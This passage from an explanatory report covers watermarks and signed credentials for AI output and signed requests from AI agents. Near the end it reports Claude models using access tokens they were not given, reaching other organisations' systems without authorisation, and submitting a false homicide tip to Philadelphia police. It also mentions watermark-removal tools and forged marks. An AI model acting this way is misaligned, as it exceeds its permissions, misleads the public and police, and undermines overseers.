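China's rules are unusual in matching the notice to the strength of the evidence that content is AI-generated. A platform shows the firmest notice when it finds the generator's metadata, a weaker one when only the user has declared AI use, and a third when it only detects signs of AI. But China doesn't require the metadata to be signed, so a forger could add an AI mark to a real photograph and trigger the firmest notice. India dropped a proposal to require labels covering at least 10% of an image but kept the requirement for permanent metadata.

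### The dispute over feasibility

California requires AI providers' disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". In their Microsoft study, Young and colleagues argue that current technology cannot achieve this, because screenshots drop manifests and determined attackers can erase watermarks. Microsoft has an interest in the matter because it must comply with the law, but independent tests by Abud and colleagues support the same conclusion.

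The legislators anticipated this objection. The Act requires permanence only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the EU qualifies its own four requirements in the same way. The law can therefore be read as requiring the best marks available, and a provider has not necessarily violated it if a determined attacker eventually removes a good watermark. Lawmakers can also point out that platforms and some AI developers did little voluntarily. Most people who post AI pictures don't attack watermarks, so even removable marks would reach many viewers.

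The qualification weakens Microsoft's objection but leaves companies unsure how much robustness is enough. It could also mislead the public, because people who hear that AI marks are permanent may be even more likely to assume that an unmarked picture is genuine.

Young and colleagues also worry that the law may oblige platforms to display insecure metadata, and this concern is harder to dismiss. A platform in California must show provenance data that "reliably indicates" AI generation or camera capture, so it has grounds to leave weak evidence out of its main label. But it must also let users inspect all the available data about the system or device. Some of that data may follow a recognised standard and still be easy to fake, such as IPTC's unsigned field for AI images. From 2028, millions of cheap cameras may add their own records, and the Act sets no minimum security level for the cameras'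 keys. Another fault like the Nikon Z6III's could then put a false "captured with a camera" notice on many platforms at once.

Platforms could limit the damage by reserving their prominent notices for well-protected signers and putting everything else behind a link with a warning. The Act seems to allow this. It would be better if legislators or regulators confirmed that before January 2027, because a company afraid of daily penalties may otherwise think it safer to display everything.

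### Caller ID as a precedent

The United States has already tried compulsory attestation on its telephone network. Callers can easily fake the number on a recipient's screen, so in December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which led to a requirement that phone companies sign calls. The system, STIR/SHAKEN, uses certificates from approved authorities, as C2PA does. The caller's phone company signs a short record containing both numbers, the time and one of three attestation levels, and the recipient's company checks it.

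Level A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that the customer may use the number. Level C means it can confirm neither, typically because the call came from another network. The levels do not indicate whether the caller is honest.

Large phone companies had to start signing calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and smaller ones followed. TransNexus, a firm that sells call-authentication software, found that only about 40% of calls in its data still had a signature on arrival in 2024. Older equipment can't carry the signature, so a call loses it if any link on the route uses that equipment. A photograph can lose its credential in the same way. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not propose rules for these older networks until April 2025.

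Robocalls didn't clearly fall. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021, when the mandate began, and 52.8 billion in 2024. These estimates include wanted calls such as appointment reminders, so fraudulent calls could still have fallen. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls did drop by more than half between 2021 and 2024.

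Signing alone doesn't explain that drop. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying traffic from a huge car-warranty scam, and it later reported that those calls had fallen by 99%. Signatures can help investigators trace a call to the company that let it onto the network, but someone still has to act against that company.

The mandate also produced false attestations. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom had given the calls level A, even though the displayed number belonged to someone unconnected with the calls. The signature was genuine, but the company had relied on its customer's word instead of checking that the customer had the right to use the number. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case.

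Since September 2025, regulators have required a phone company that has to sign calls to use its own certificate, even if it hires another firm to do the technical work, so that the signature identifies the company responsible. California's law has no equivalent rule for the capture devices it will cover in 2028. It requires their makers to attach a record but doesn't specify how carefully they must check what they sign.

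## Attesting AI-generated text and files

A company that runs an AI model generates the output itself, so unlike Lingo Telecom, it can know what it is vouching for. But a mark on AI output can stand for several claims, and readers can easily assume the company made a stronger claim than it did.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a woman who says she was at the demonstration emails the newspaper an account of about 300 words, and an editor wonders whether AI wrote it. A mark in the text might mean that an AI provider processed it, which would be true if she wrote it in Turkish and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate it. It might also mean that a particular model composed the account, or that a known model, given a known prompt and settings, produced exactly these words.

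| Claim | Watermark | Signed credential | Proof of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| This provider processed the content | Gives a probability | States it, on the signer's word | Can show it, if the provider has identified its model or machines |
| This model wrote it | Cannot separate writing from editing | Can name the model, on the signer's word | Shows which model produced the words, but not who supplied the ideas |
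| This exact computation ran | No | No | Yes |
| Use in late 2026 | Text from Claude, Gemini and some OpenAI products; many AI images | Many files from the same three companies | Not part of their marking schemes |

A credential can hold more detail than a watermark. In OpenAI's developer guide, a sample result for an image gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation. All three depend on OpenAI telling the truth. The woman's email has no manifest, so the editor could only test it for a watermark.

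### Proving that a computation ran

The third claim matters to a customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper one. It could also matter to a court that needs to know what a system produced from a particular prompt. There are two main ways to support this claim.

The first uses a processor with a secure mode, which hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the hash also covers the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the program signs the prompt, settings and output, an outsider can check that this model produced this output. Phones at C2PA's stricter security level do something similar to prove that their signing software is intact. The outsider has to trust the chip's maker, and someone must have inspected the program.

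The second is a cryptographic proof. The provider publishes a fingerprint-like commitment to the weights, then generates a short proof that the output was computed from those weights and the input. The proof can be checked without trusting the chip or seeing the weights. However, generating it takes far more computation than running the model, so it is expensive for large models.

Both methods must also record the random numbers that the model used to choose its words, or the same prompt could lead to a different answer. Both apply to an exact output, so the proof would no longer match if the woman changed a comma before sending her email. A proof about a secret model means little to an outsider unless the provider says which model the commitment represents. It is easier to identify a model that anyone can download, because anyone can hash its weights.

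### How a key leaves a pattern in the words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every candidate and uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey" without much change in meaning. When the watermark is on, a secret key and the few preceding words replace the ordinary random number. Someone with the key can later check whether the words in a text fit the choices the key would have produced.

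Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. In the published method, the software draws several candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities, then uses the key and the preceding words to give each one scores of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in knock-out rounds, in which the higher score wins. Claude would almost never call the weather "nubilous", so that word is rarely a candidate and the watermark can't force it into the text. If only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the candidates are all the same and the watermark leaves no trace.

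Anthropic's announcement drew complaints about quality. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that a writing tool should not sacrifice clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. But the model already chose words at random, and the watermark only changes the source of randomness, so the writing should be just as good on average. The objection would be serious if the watermark replaced the best word with a worse one. Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality by watermarking part of Gemini's traffic, and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a coarse measure, but a side-by-side comparison by human raters also found no difference.

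Watermarking can also subtly reduce the variety of a model's answers. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's text watermark paper, explains this in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all possible keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half might lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the odds are still even, but a provider that always uses the same key has shifted them. In some older schemes, the key and the preceding words fixed the choice completely, so repeated requests gave less varied answers. OpenAI's method, called textGrain, limits how much of the model's freedom to choose words the watermark may use up.

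### Why length matters

A detector looks for a small bias spread over many words. In a simplified model, each word scores 0 or 1. The scores average 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.55 in marked text. For a single unmarked word, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 0.5. For the average of n words it is 0.5/√n, provided the scores are independent. The marked text's advantage, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

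0.05 ÷ (0.5/√n) = 0.1√n

The signal is 1 standard deviation at 100 words and 4 at 1,600, so doubling it takes four times as much text. The detection rates below are calculated from the same model using the bell curve. A false positive is an unmarked text that the detector reports as marked.

| Words | Signal in standard deviations | Marked texts detected, with 1% false positives | With 0.1% false positives |
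|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 400 | 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 900 | 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 95% | 82% |

Real scores are not fully independent. For example, a repeated phrase can get the same scores each time, so each repeat adds less evidence than the formula assumes.

Real watermarks can also be stronger than this. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of textGrain on psychology texts, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. In the simplified model, those rates correspond to a signal of about 0.2√n for n tokens. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where the language model has fewer words to choose from.

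Editing weakens the signal quickly. 樊 reports that in a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. This is probably because each word's score depends on the words before it, so one replacement spoils several scores. If a score survives only when the word itself and the two before it are unchanged, random edits to 10% of the words preserve 0.9³, or 73%, of the signal, and edits to 25% preserve 42%. This simplified model would predict detection rates of 65% and 23%, fairly close to OpenAI's results.

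The woman's 300-word account is therefore long enough for the editor to detect a good watermark if she sent it exactly as the model wrote it. If she rephrased a quarter of it, the editor probably wouldn't detect the watermark.

### Claude's marking since August 2026

As a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic committed to marking the output of every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. It has since added marks to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists support for text watermarks and file credentials in models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2.

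The text watermark applies worldwide, both in Anthropic's own products and when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Article 50 doesn't require this for text that is never used in the EU, but Anthropic says it applied the watermark globally because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The watermark's key contains no information about the user, so a detector can't trace a text to a person or conversation.

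When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches a C2PA credential. This happens only on platforms that offer Claude's file features, so the credential covers fewer products than the text watermark. Anyone can look for the credential with Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which runs in the browser without uploading the file. That avoids much of the privacy problem McCollum found in other checking tools. The checker can't read text watermarks, and it reports only that Claude may have made or processed the file.

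An organisation that wants to test text must apply for access to a detector in private preview. Anthropic says eligible applicants are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. The newspaper could apply, but its witness could not run the same test to contest the result.

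One reason to restrict the detector is that most text watermarks use the same key for marking and detection. Susser and colleagues note that anyone holding the key could put the provider's mark on other text. An attacker may not need the key. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis, cites research that ETH Zurich presented in 2024, in which attackers forged marks on human-written text with more than 80% success for under $50. That work predates Claude's watermark and doesn't show that Claude's can be forged, but it is a good reason not to treat any text watermark as proof.

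Anthropic acknowledges that short passages give too little evidence, and that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation by another tool can erase the watermark. Content that must be exact, such as code, carries less of the watermark because it leaves the model less choice of words, although comments in the code allow some. On six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model picks among candidate words. Developers often reduce that freedom to get more consistent answers.

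The most important limit is that detection can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. The day before Anthropic published its technical explanation, Stan (2026) complained in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude would mark text it had only proofread, which the EU exempts, while publishers could run fully AI-written articles without a label. The explanation partly answers this. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. The criticism still holds for heavier editing, and especially for translation, because Claude chooses every word, so a translated account would carry a full watermark even if every observation in it was the writer's.

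Some users have tried to avoid the watermark. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that one developer disliked Anthropic's approach, so he released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Small businesses also complained, as did Reddit users, who argued that Anthropic was going further than the law required.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI began with images in 2024, when it started adding credentials to those made by its DALL·E 3 generator. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company had become a certified C2PA generator, was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images, and was previewing a public verification tool. In July, OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to audio.

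OpenAI was slower with text. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, it shelved an earlier text watermark in 2024 after its research found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would use the product less if it were introduced. A company that marks text while its competitors don't may lose customers, and a legal duty on all of them removes much of that risk. OpenAI announced textGrain in October 2026, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explicitly presents textGrain as a response to the AI Act.

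Google developed SynthID for images, video, audio and text. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses it in Gemini and has released the code for the text version. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google opened its detector for images and video to users worldwide on 7 October 2026.

| Company | Text watermark | Marks on other output | What the public can check |
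|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA credentials on supported files | Credentials in files |
| OpenAI | textGrain, on by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere | C2PA and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio | Images, audio and PDFs |
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID on images, video and audio | SynthID in images and video |

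OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing missed watermarks and false positives. OpenAI's regional rollout of text watermarks suggests that a provider can limit them to the EU, at least in its own apps. Anthropic's approach covers more text, including text generated in Brazil and later published in France.

### Whether one provider's detector can read another's marks

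Any C2PA tool can read a credential from any of these companies, although validators may differ on whether it counts as trusted. Watermarks are much less compatible. Claude's text watermark is based on Google's published method, but Google can't detect it without Anthropic's key. Anthropic says its own detector can't recognise other companies' marks.

The situation is better for images because some companies use SynthID under an arrangement with Google. Romero reports that Google's detector already works with content from some other companies and will work with Apple's models "soon". OpenAI's checker accepts any image, but OpenAI says it looks only for signals from its own tools. A Gemini image could therefore contain a SynthID watermark and still get no match from OpenAI's checker.

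The number of text schemes is growing. On 2 December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* introduced another watermark and detector, with detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The newspaper's editor would need access to four detectors to test the woman's email for marks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Each additional test also adds a chance of a false alarm. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and the errors are independent, at least one of four detectors would flag 3.9% of unmarked texts, and at least one of ten would flag 9.6%.

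A May 2026 study for the European Commission defines interoperability as the feasibility of detecting marks from any provider and technology in a single way. A service that sends each query to every provider could meet the EU Code's February 2027 deadline for compatible detectors without sharing any keys. It would need a stricter threshold for each detector, or the false alarms would add up.

Even then, the result would depend on each provider's honesty. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that only the provider holding the key can run its test, so nobody else can confirm the result. A provider can sign a detection report to show who issued it, but that doesn't let anyone else repeat the test.

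### Models that anyone can download

A provider can watermark a hosted model's output because it controls the software that chooses the words. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the user controls that software. Google's free code lets users add a watermark, but anyone who wants unmarked text can leave it out. A watermark built into the weights would be harder to avoid, but the final EU Code doesn't require one.

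This limits what even an excellent detector can find. If models that mark their output produce 70% of the AI text that reaches a website, and the detectors catch 80% of that, the site will identify 56% of its AI text. It will identify a much smaller share of the AI text from people who want to deceive, because they can choose a model that doesn't mark its output or use one to rewrite marked text. Susser and colleagues warn that such blind spots would remain even if every major provider cooperated.

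The newspaper's editor therefore learns very little about the email from a negative result. The woman may have written it herself, or anyone could have generated it on a laptop. Credentials have the same gap, since a person running an image model locally can choose not to sign its output. Marks on AI output are most useful for identifying content from people who used the large commercial services and didn't try to hide it.

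### Writers with good reasons to use AI

Those people include many who have done nothing wrong. Masnick argues on the blog Techdirt that a label indicating only whether someone used AI treats non-native English speakers and some disabled people the same as those who misuse it. For example, a yes-or-no AI mark could make an editor doubt the newspaper witness's account because she used AI to translate it, even though a human translator would have left no mark.

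Watermark detection tests whether a text's word choices match a secret key, so it doesn't depend on judging the writer's style. Li Chen and Kim, who set out to build their own watermark, note that detectors based on statistical patterns have error rates that vary with writing style, topic and length. A person with a limited vocabulary might set off such a detector without using AI. A human writer could match a watermark's key only by accident, and there is no obvious reason why non-native writers would do so more often. Susser and colleagues still recommend studying whether false positives affect some groups more than others, which seems wise before schools rely on the results.

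This reply protects people who didn't use AI, but not the witness, who did. In the IBM article *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon*, Bergmann (2026) rejects the fear that Claude's watermark will be a "scarlet letter" for everyone who uses AI. The watermark is indeed invisible, contains no name and is barely detectable after light proofreading. But educational organisations can apply for Anthropic's detector, and if a university punishes every detected use of AI without asking how it was used, it will punish a student who had permission to translate notes with it.

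The probability that a flagged text is AI-generated also depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, 50 of which came from a marked model, with a detector that catches 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, the detector would flag 47.5 marked essays and 9.5 unmarked ones, so one accusation in six would be false. If only ten of the essays came from the model, about half the accusations would be false. A 1% false positive rate therefore doesn't mean that a flagged essay is 99% likely to be AI-generated.

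Better detection would reduce those errors but wouldn't settle who deserves credit. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even perfect detection might be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually. One researcher can work out an original argument and let Claude phrase it, while another can copy someone else's idea by hand and leave no watermark. A university would do better to ask a student for drafts or discuss the essay in person. The newspaper's editor can phone the witness and ask what she saw.

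## Attesting the actions of AI agents

An online shop that gets an order from an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks for someone) has a few seconds to check it and may ship the goods the same day, whereas an editor can take an afternoon to check an emailed account before printing it. Agents also act mainly through text that has to be exact, such as form fields and commands to other programs, and this text has as little room for a watermark as code does. Anyone who wants to attest an agent's action therefore has to sign the request or keep a trustworthy record of it.

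### One purchase

Suppose the photojournalist from the demonstration has broken a lens. He asks a shopping agent to buy another with the same mount, for no more than €900, to arrive by Friday. The agent compares several shops, finds a lens for €850 including delivery, and pays with his card.

The shop needs to know which agent sent the order and which company operates it. Without attestation, the shop sees only a connection from a data centre and a line of text naming the program, and the program can put any name there.

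The shop and the bank also need to know whether the photojournalist authorised the order, and within what limits. Recognising the agent isn't enough, because the same agent shops for thousands of people, some of whom may have asked it only to compare prices.

If a photojournalist has an AI agent order a lens and the wrong one arrives, everyone involved will want a reliable record of what the agent did, including the product it chose and the price it accepted. The photojournalist's instruction and the order the shop received can both be genuine and still not match.

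### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that deals with the agent's identity. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a method for signing requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. For the lens, it would go like this:

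1. The agent's provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent contacts the shop, its software signs the shop's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. A proxy, such as a delivery network that receives the shop's traffic, can do this instead.
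4. If the signature is valid, the shop can recognise the same provider next time, and admit, limit or block its agents.

The shop and the provider don't need to arrange anything beforehand. But a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed those details. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address, so the method is better for recognising honest providers than for catching dishonest ones.

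The minimum signature covers less than a C2PA manifest does, because it can leave out the page and everything the agent typed. Such a signature would still be valid on a different order to the same shop until it expired, and Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. A provider can prevent this reuse by also signing the page address and a hash of the content. The draft doesn't require the hash, because most automated traffic only reads pages and hashing would delay requests that do send content. Leaving out the hash is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but a shop would be wise to require the fuller signature before it accepts an order.

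The method also has no revocation mechanism. If a key leaks, the provider can remove it from the published address, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example. That is better than the months for which one C2PA tool accepted a revoked certificate, but an agent can place many orders in a day.

In September 2026 the working group published the method as its own draft, replacing one that Meunier and Major had last revised in August. The IETF intends the method to become a standard, but the draft is still a work in progress, and this version expires on 5 March 2027.

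### Permission to spend

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, handles authorisation with signed statements called mandates. If the photojournalist is present at the checkout, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and he approves the purchase with a key in his phone's protected hardware. If he wants the agent to buy while he is working, he first signs an "intent mandate" stating what it may buy. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures.

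A program can confirm that €850 is less than €900. Checking "the same mount" is harder, because the agent has to work out which mount the photojournalist's camera has and whether the shop's description is accurate. The signature proves that he set the condition, but not that the lens meets it.

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, with Cloudflare as a partner. It uses the same kind of signed web request as the IETF draft, but ties each signature to a particular shop and page and marks whether the agent is browsing or paying. The company behind the agent holds the private key. Visa approves agents and publishes their public keys, and the shop or its proxy checks the signatures. A valid signature therefore shows that Visa has approved the agent, much as a C2PA certificate shows that an authority has accepted a camera. The signature is weaker evidence of what the buyer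 agreed to than a mandate the buyer has signed.

The US standards agency, NIST, started later and with a broader question. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise software and AI agents, and asked for comments. The paper proposes testing existing standards instead of inventing a new signature. One is OAuth, which many websites already use to let other programs act on a user's account. The user approves a limited permission, a server issues the program an access token for that permission, and the website checks the token with each request.

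A service may accept a token from anybody who has it, and this weakness matters more with agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached data that should have required a token or a payment. In one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 came across working access tokens for a local government's property map and used them to send requests to the server behind it. The tokens were genuine, but nobody had given the model permission to use them. A mandate that names the agent and the task would be harder to misuse in this way if the service checked both.

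### Records of what an agent did

The agent's provider normally keeps a log of its actions, and could change the log after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable. Suppose the entries for the lens are the agent's choice of product (e₁), the basket (e₂) and the payment (e₃). Each hash includes the one before it:

h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

If the provider rewrote e₁ to name a different lens, all three hashes would change. The provider could recalculate them, so it has to sign the latest hash regularly and give it to someone outside the company, such as the bank or an auditor, who can later compare it with the log.

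For a large log, the provider can combine the hashes in pairs and repeat the process on the results until one hash covers the whole log. An auditor who has that top hash needs only about log₂ n others to confirm that a particular entry is in a log of n entries. For 481 million entries, that is 29 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Public logs of this kind already record the certificates that websites use for HTTPS, and browsers such as Chrome require certificates from public authorities to appear in them.

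The figure of 481 million comes from a search described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which deals with cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator, the company noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those.

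Tamper-evident logging would not have helped anyone find the fourth incident sooner, because nobody had altered the record and the people searching had looked in the wrong place. It also can't reveal an action that the operator never recorded. But it does let outsiders rely on a company's records without taking its word that they are unchanged, which would be useful in disputes where the company has the most reason to change them.

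| Scheme | What is signed | Who holds the key | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The site's domain, the key's address and the validity period; page and content optional | The agent's provider | The site or its proxy | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | The basket, or the buyer's limits | The shop for the basket; the buyer's device for approval | The shop and payment companies | Published September 2025 |
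| Trusted Agent Protocol | A request to a particular shop and page | The agent's company | The shop or its proxy, with public keys from Visa | Introduced October 2025 |
| NIST's agent identity project | No new signature; it concerns existing standards such as OAuth | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Concept paper, February 2026 |
| Tamper-evident log | The latest hash of the log | The log's operator | Auditors and others who have kept earlier hashes | Long established for web certificates |

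### How many agents identify themselves

The best public survey is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They examined the documentation of 30 prominent agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling users or other parties by default that the agent was AI. Seven agents had stable, published names and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them. The researchers found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, that signed its requests cryptographically.

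The survey covers only what companies had documented by the end of 2025, so it may miss agents that started signing later or whose signing is undocumented. It also counts products rather than visits, and one popular agent that signs could account for more traffic than twenty that don't.

No one seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature. Meunier and Major write that most web requests are unsigned, but those include requests from everyone using an ordinary browser. The payment schemes have mostly produced lists of supporters. Google named more than 60 organisations when it announced its protocol, but we can infer very little from that about how many transactions use it, just as we can infer very little about the use of C2PA from its thousands of members.

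A count would also need to record whether anyone checked each signature. With C2PA, testers could upload a signed file and see whether a label appeared. But a shop that ignores an agent's signature still ships the order, so the buyer can't tell from the delivery that the shop skipped the check.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's report on unintended actions, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour, including a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company was using to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

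On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m. local time, the model filled in a tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia Police Department asks for information about unsolved homicides. According to Bot Mutiny, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

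Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The police would have received the same false statement whatever the model intended. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company says its view may change with further analysis.

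ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, and that the police learned of it on 7 October. In a note in its own report, Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. Counted from the tip's submission to 7 October, the delay was 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police.

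Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). News reports don't explain what prompted the company to look. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that once the police knew about the tip, they searched the site's records and found it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The operator therefore traced the action from its own records, and the police confirmed it afterwards rather than tracing a suspicious tip back to Anthropic.

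The coverage doesn't mention a signature on the request. If the request had been signed and the police site had checked the signature, the site could have refused the submission or marked it as coming from Anthropic's software. That would have helped, because a homicide tip from an AI company's test is easy to dismiss. But both conditions are a lot to expect for a city website, and if nobody had checked the signature, the tip would still have gone into the spam folder. Most of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing what its own model had done. A signature addressed to the police would not have changed that, though better monitoring might have. The company says it has since built tools that blocked all the cases in the report during testing, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

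Even if the tip had carried the minimum signature in the IETF draft, the police could have established only that a key published by Anthropic had signed a request to their site. To prove which message the request carried, they would also have needed a hash of the content, which the draft makes optional.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification. He has a point, since the public knows about the tip only because Anthropic, which sent it, looked for it, found it and decided to publish. A tamper-evident log could let an outside reviewer confirm what the model submitted and when, but someone would still have to give the reviewer access.

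### How actions compare with photographs

| Point of comparison | Signed photograph | Signed action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature on something false or unwanted | Possible, as with the Nikon Z6III | Possible if someone misleads the agent |
| Missing signature | Weak evidence, since most genuine pictures lack one | Weak evidence while signing is optional |
| Route to the person who checks | Often through several companies that change the file | Usually straight to one service, or through a proxy it chose |
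| When the check matters | Perhaps years later | Usually within seconds, then again if there is a dispute |
| Who can insist on a signature | Hardly anyone, once the picture is in circulation | The service that receives the request |
| Who loses if nobody checks | Mostly the viewers | Often the service itself |

Misleading an agent is the closest parallel to the Nikon case, in which the camera signed a picture whose visible part came from a memory card. Suppose one of the shops the agent visits falsely describes an older lens as the only one that fits the photojournalist's camera, and the agent believes it and buys that lens for €890. The provider's signature is valid, the price is within the signed limit, and the log accurately records the order, but the agent's reasoning relied on the shop's false claim. Protecting the signing key better would not have prevented either failure.

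Limits do reduce the damage a misled agent can cause, a safeguard with no real equivalent for photographs. The shop could not have got more than €900 out of the agent, and if the photojournalist had asked to approve the basket himself, he might have noticed the wrong lens. Tighter limits reduce the possible damage further, but they also make the agent less useful to someone who wanted to delegate the purchase.

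Meunier and Major are stricter than some C2PA supporters about what a site can infer from a missing signature. They write that an unsigned request gives the site no information about the sender, including whether it is a person or a program. They recommend three results: verified, invalid, and unverified, the last for cases where the site can't get enough information to decide. If the provider's key server is down, an honest agent's request should count as unverified rather than invalid. C2PA's deployment guidance could adopt this distinction, since it currently advises readers to treat missing and invalid credentials alike, with caution.

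The largest difference between media and an agent's actions is that an action needs somebody to accept it. A forged photograph can spread as long as people believe it, regardless of its credential, but an agent's order for a lens has no effect until the shop agrees to ship it. Under the IETF draft, a site that receives an unsigned request can reject it and ask for a signature. An agent that can sign then tries again, and its provider learns immediately that signing matters.

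The shop also has its own reason to do this. Suppose it makes €60 on an €850 lens and loses the remaining €790 when an order turns out to be fraudulent. If p is the share of unsigned agent orders that are fraudulent, accepting them pays only while:

(1 − p) × 60 > p × 790

That holds as long as p is below about 7%. Above that, the shop is better off refusing unsigned orders from agents, even if no other shop does. These numbers are invented, and card rules may put the loss on someone else. But if one shop can benefit from checking signatures as soon as a few agents provide them, adoption need not stall as it did for media, where camera makers, publishers and platforms waited for each other.

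However, the shop can apply this rule only where it knows it's dealing with an agent. An agent that fills in an ordinary web form can look like a person, and people's browsers don't sign their requests. A service built for agents can require a signature from everyone who connects, but the Philadelphia tip line has to accept anonymous tips, because witnesses to a murder may be afraid to identify themselves. The police could block agents that sign, which would stop careless tests by companies that follow the rules, but an unsigned false tip from an agent would still look like one from a real witness.

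### Privacy

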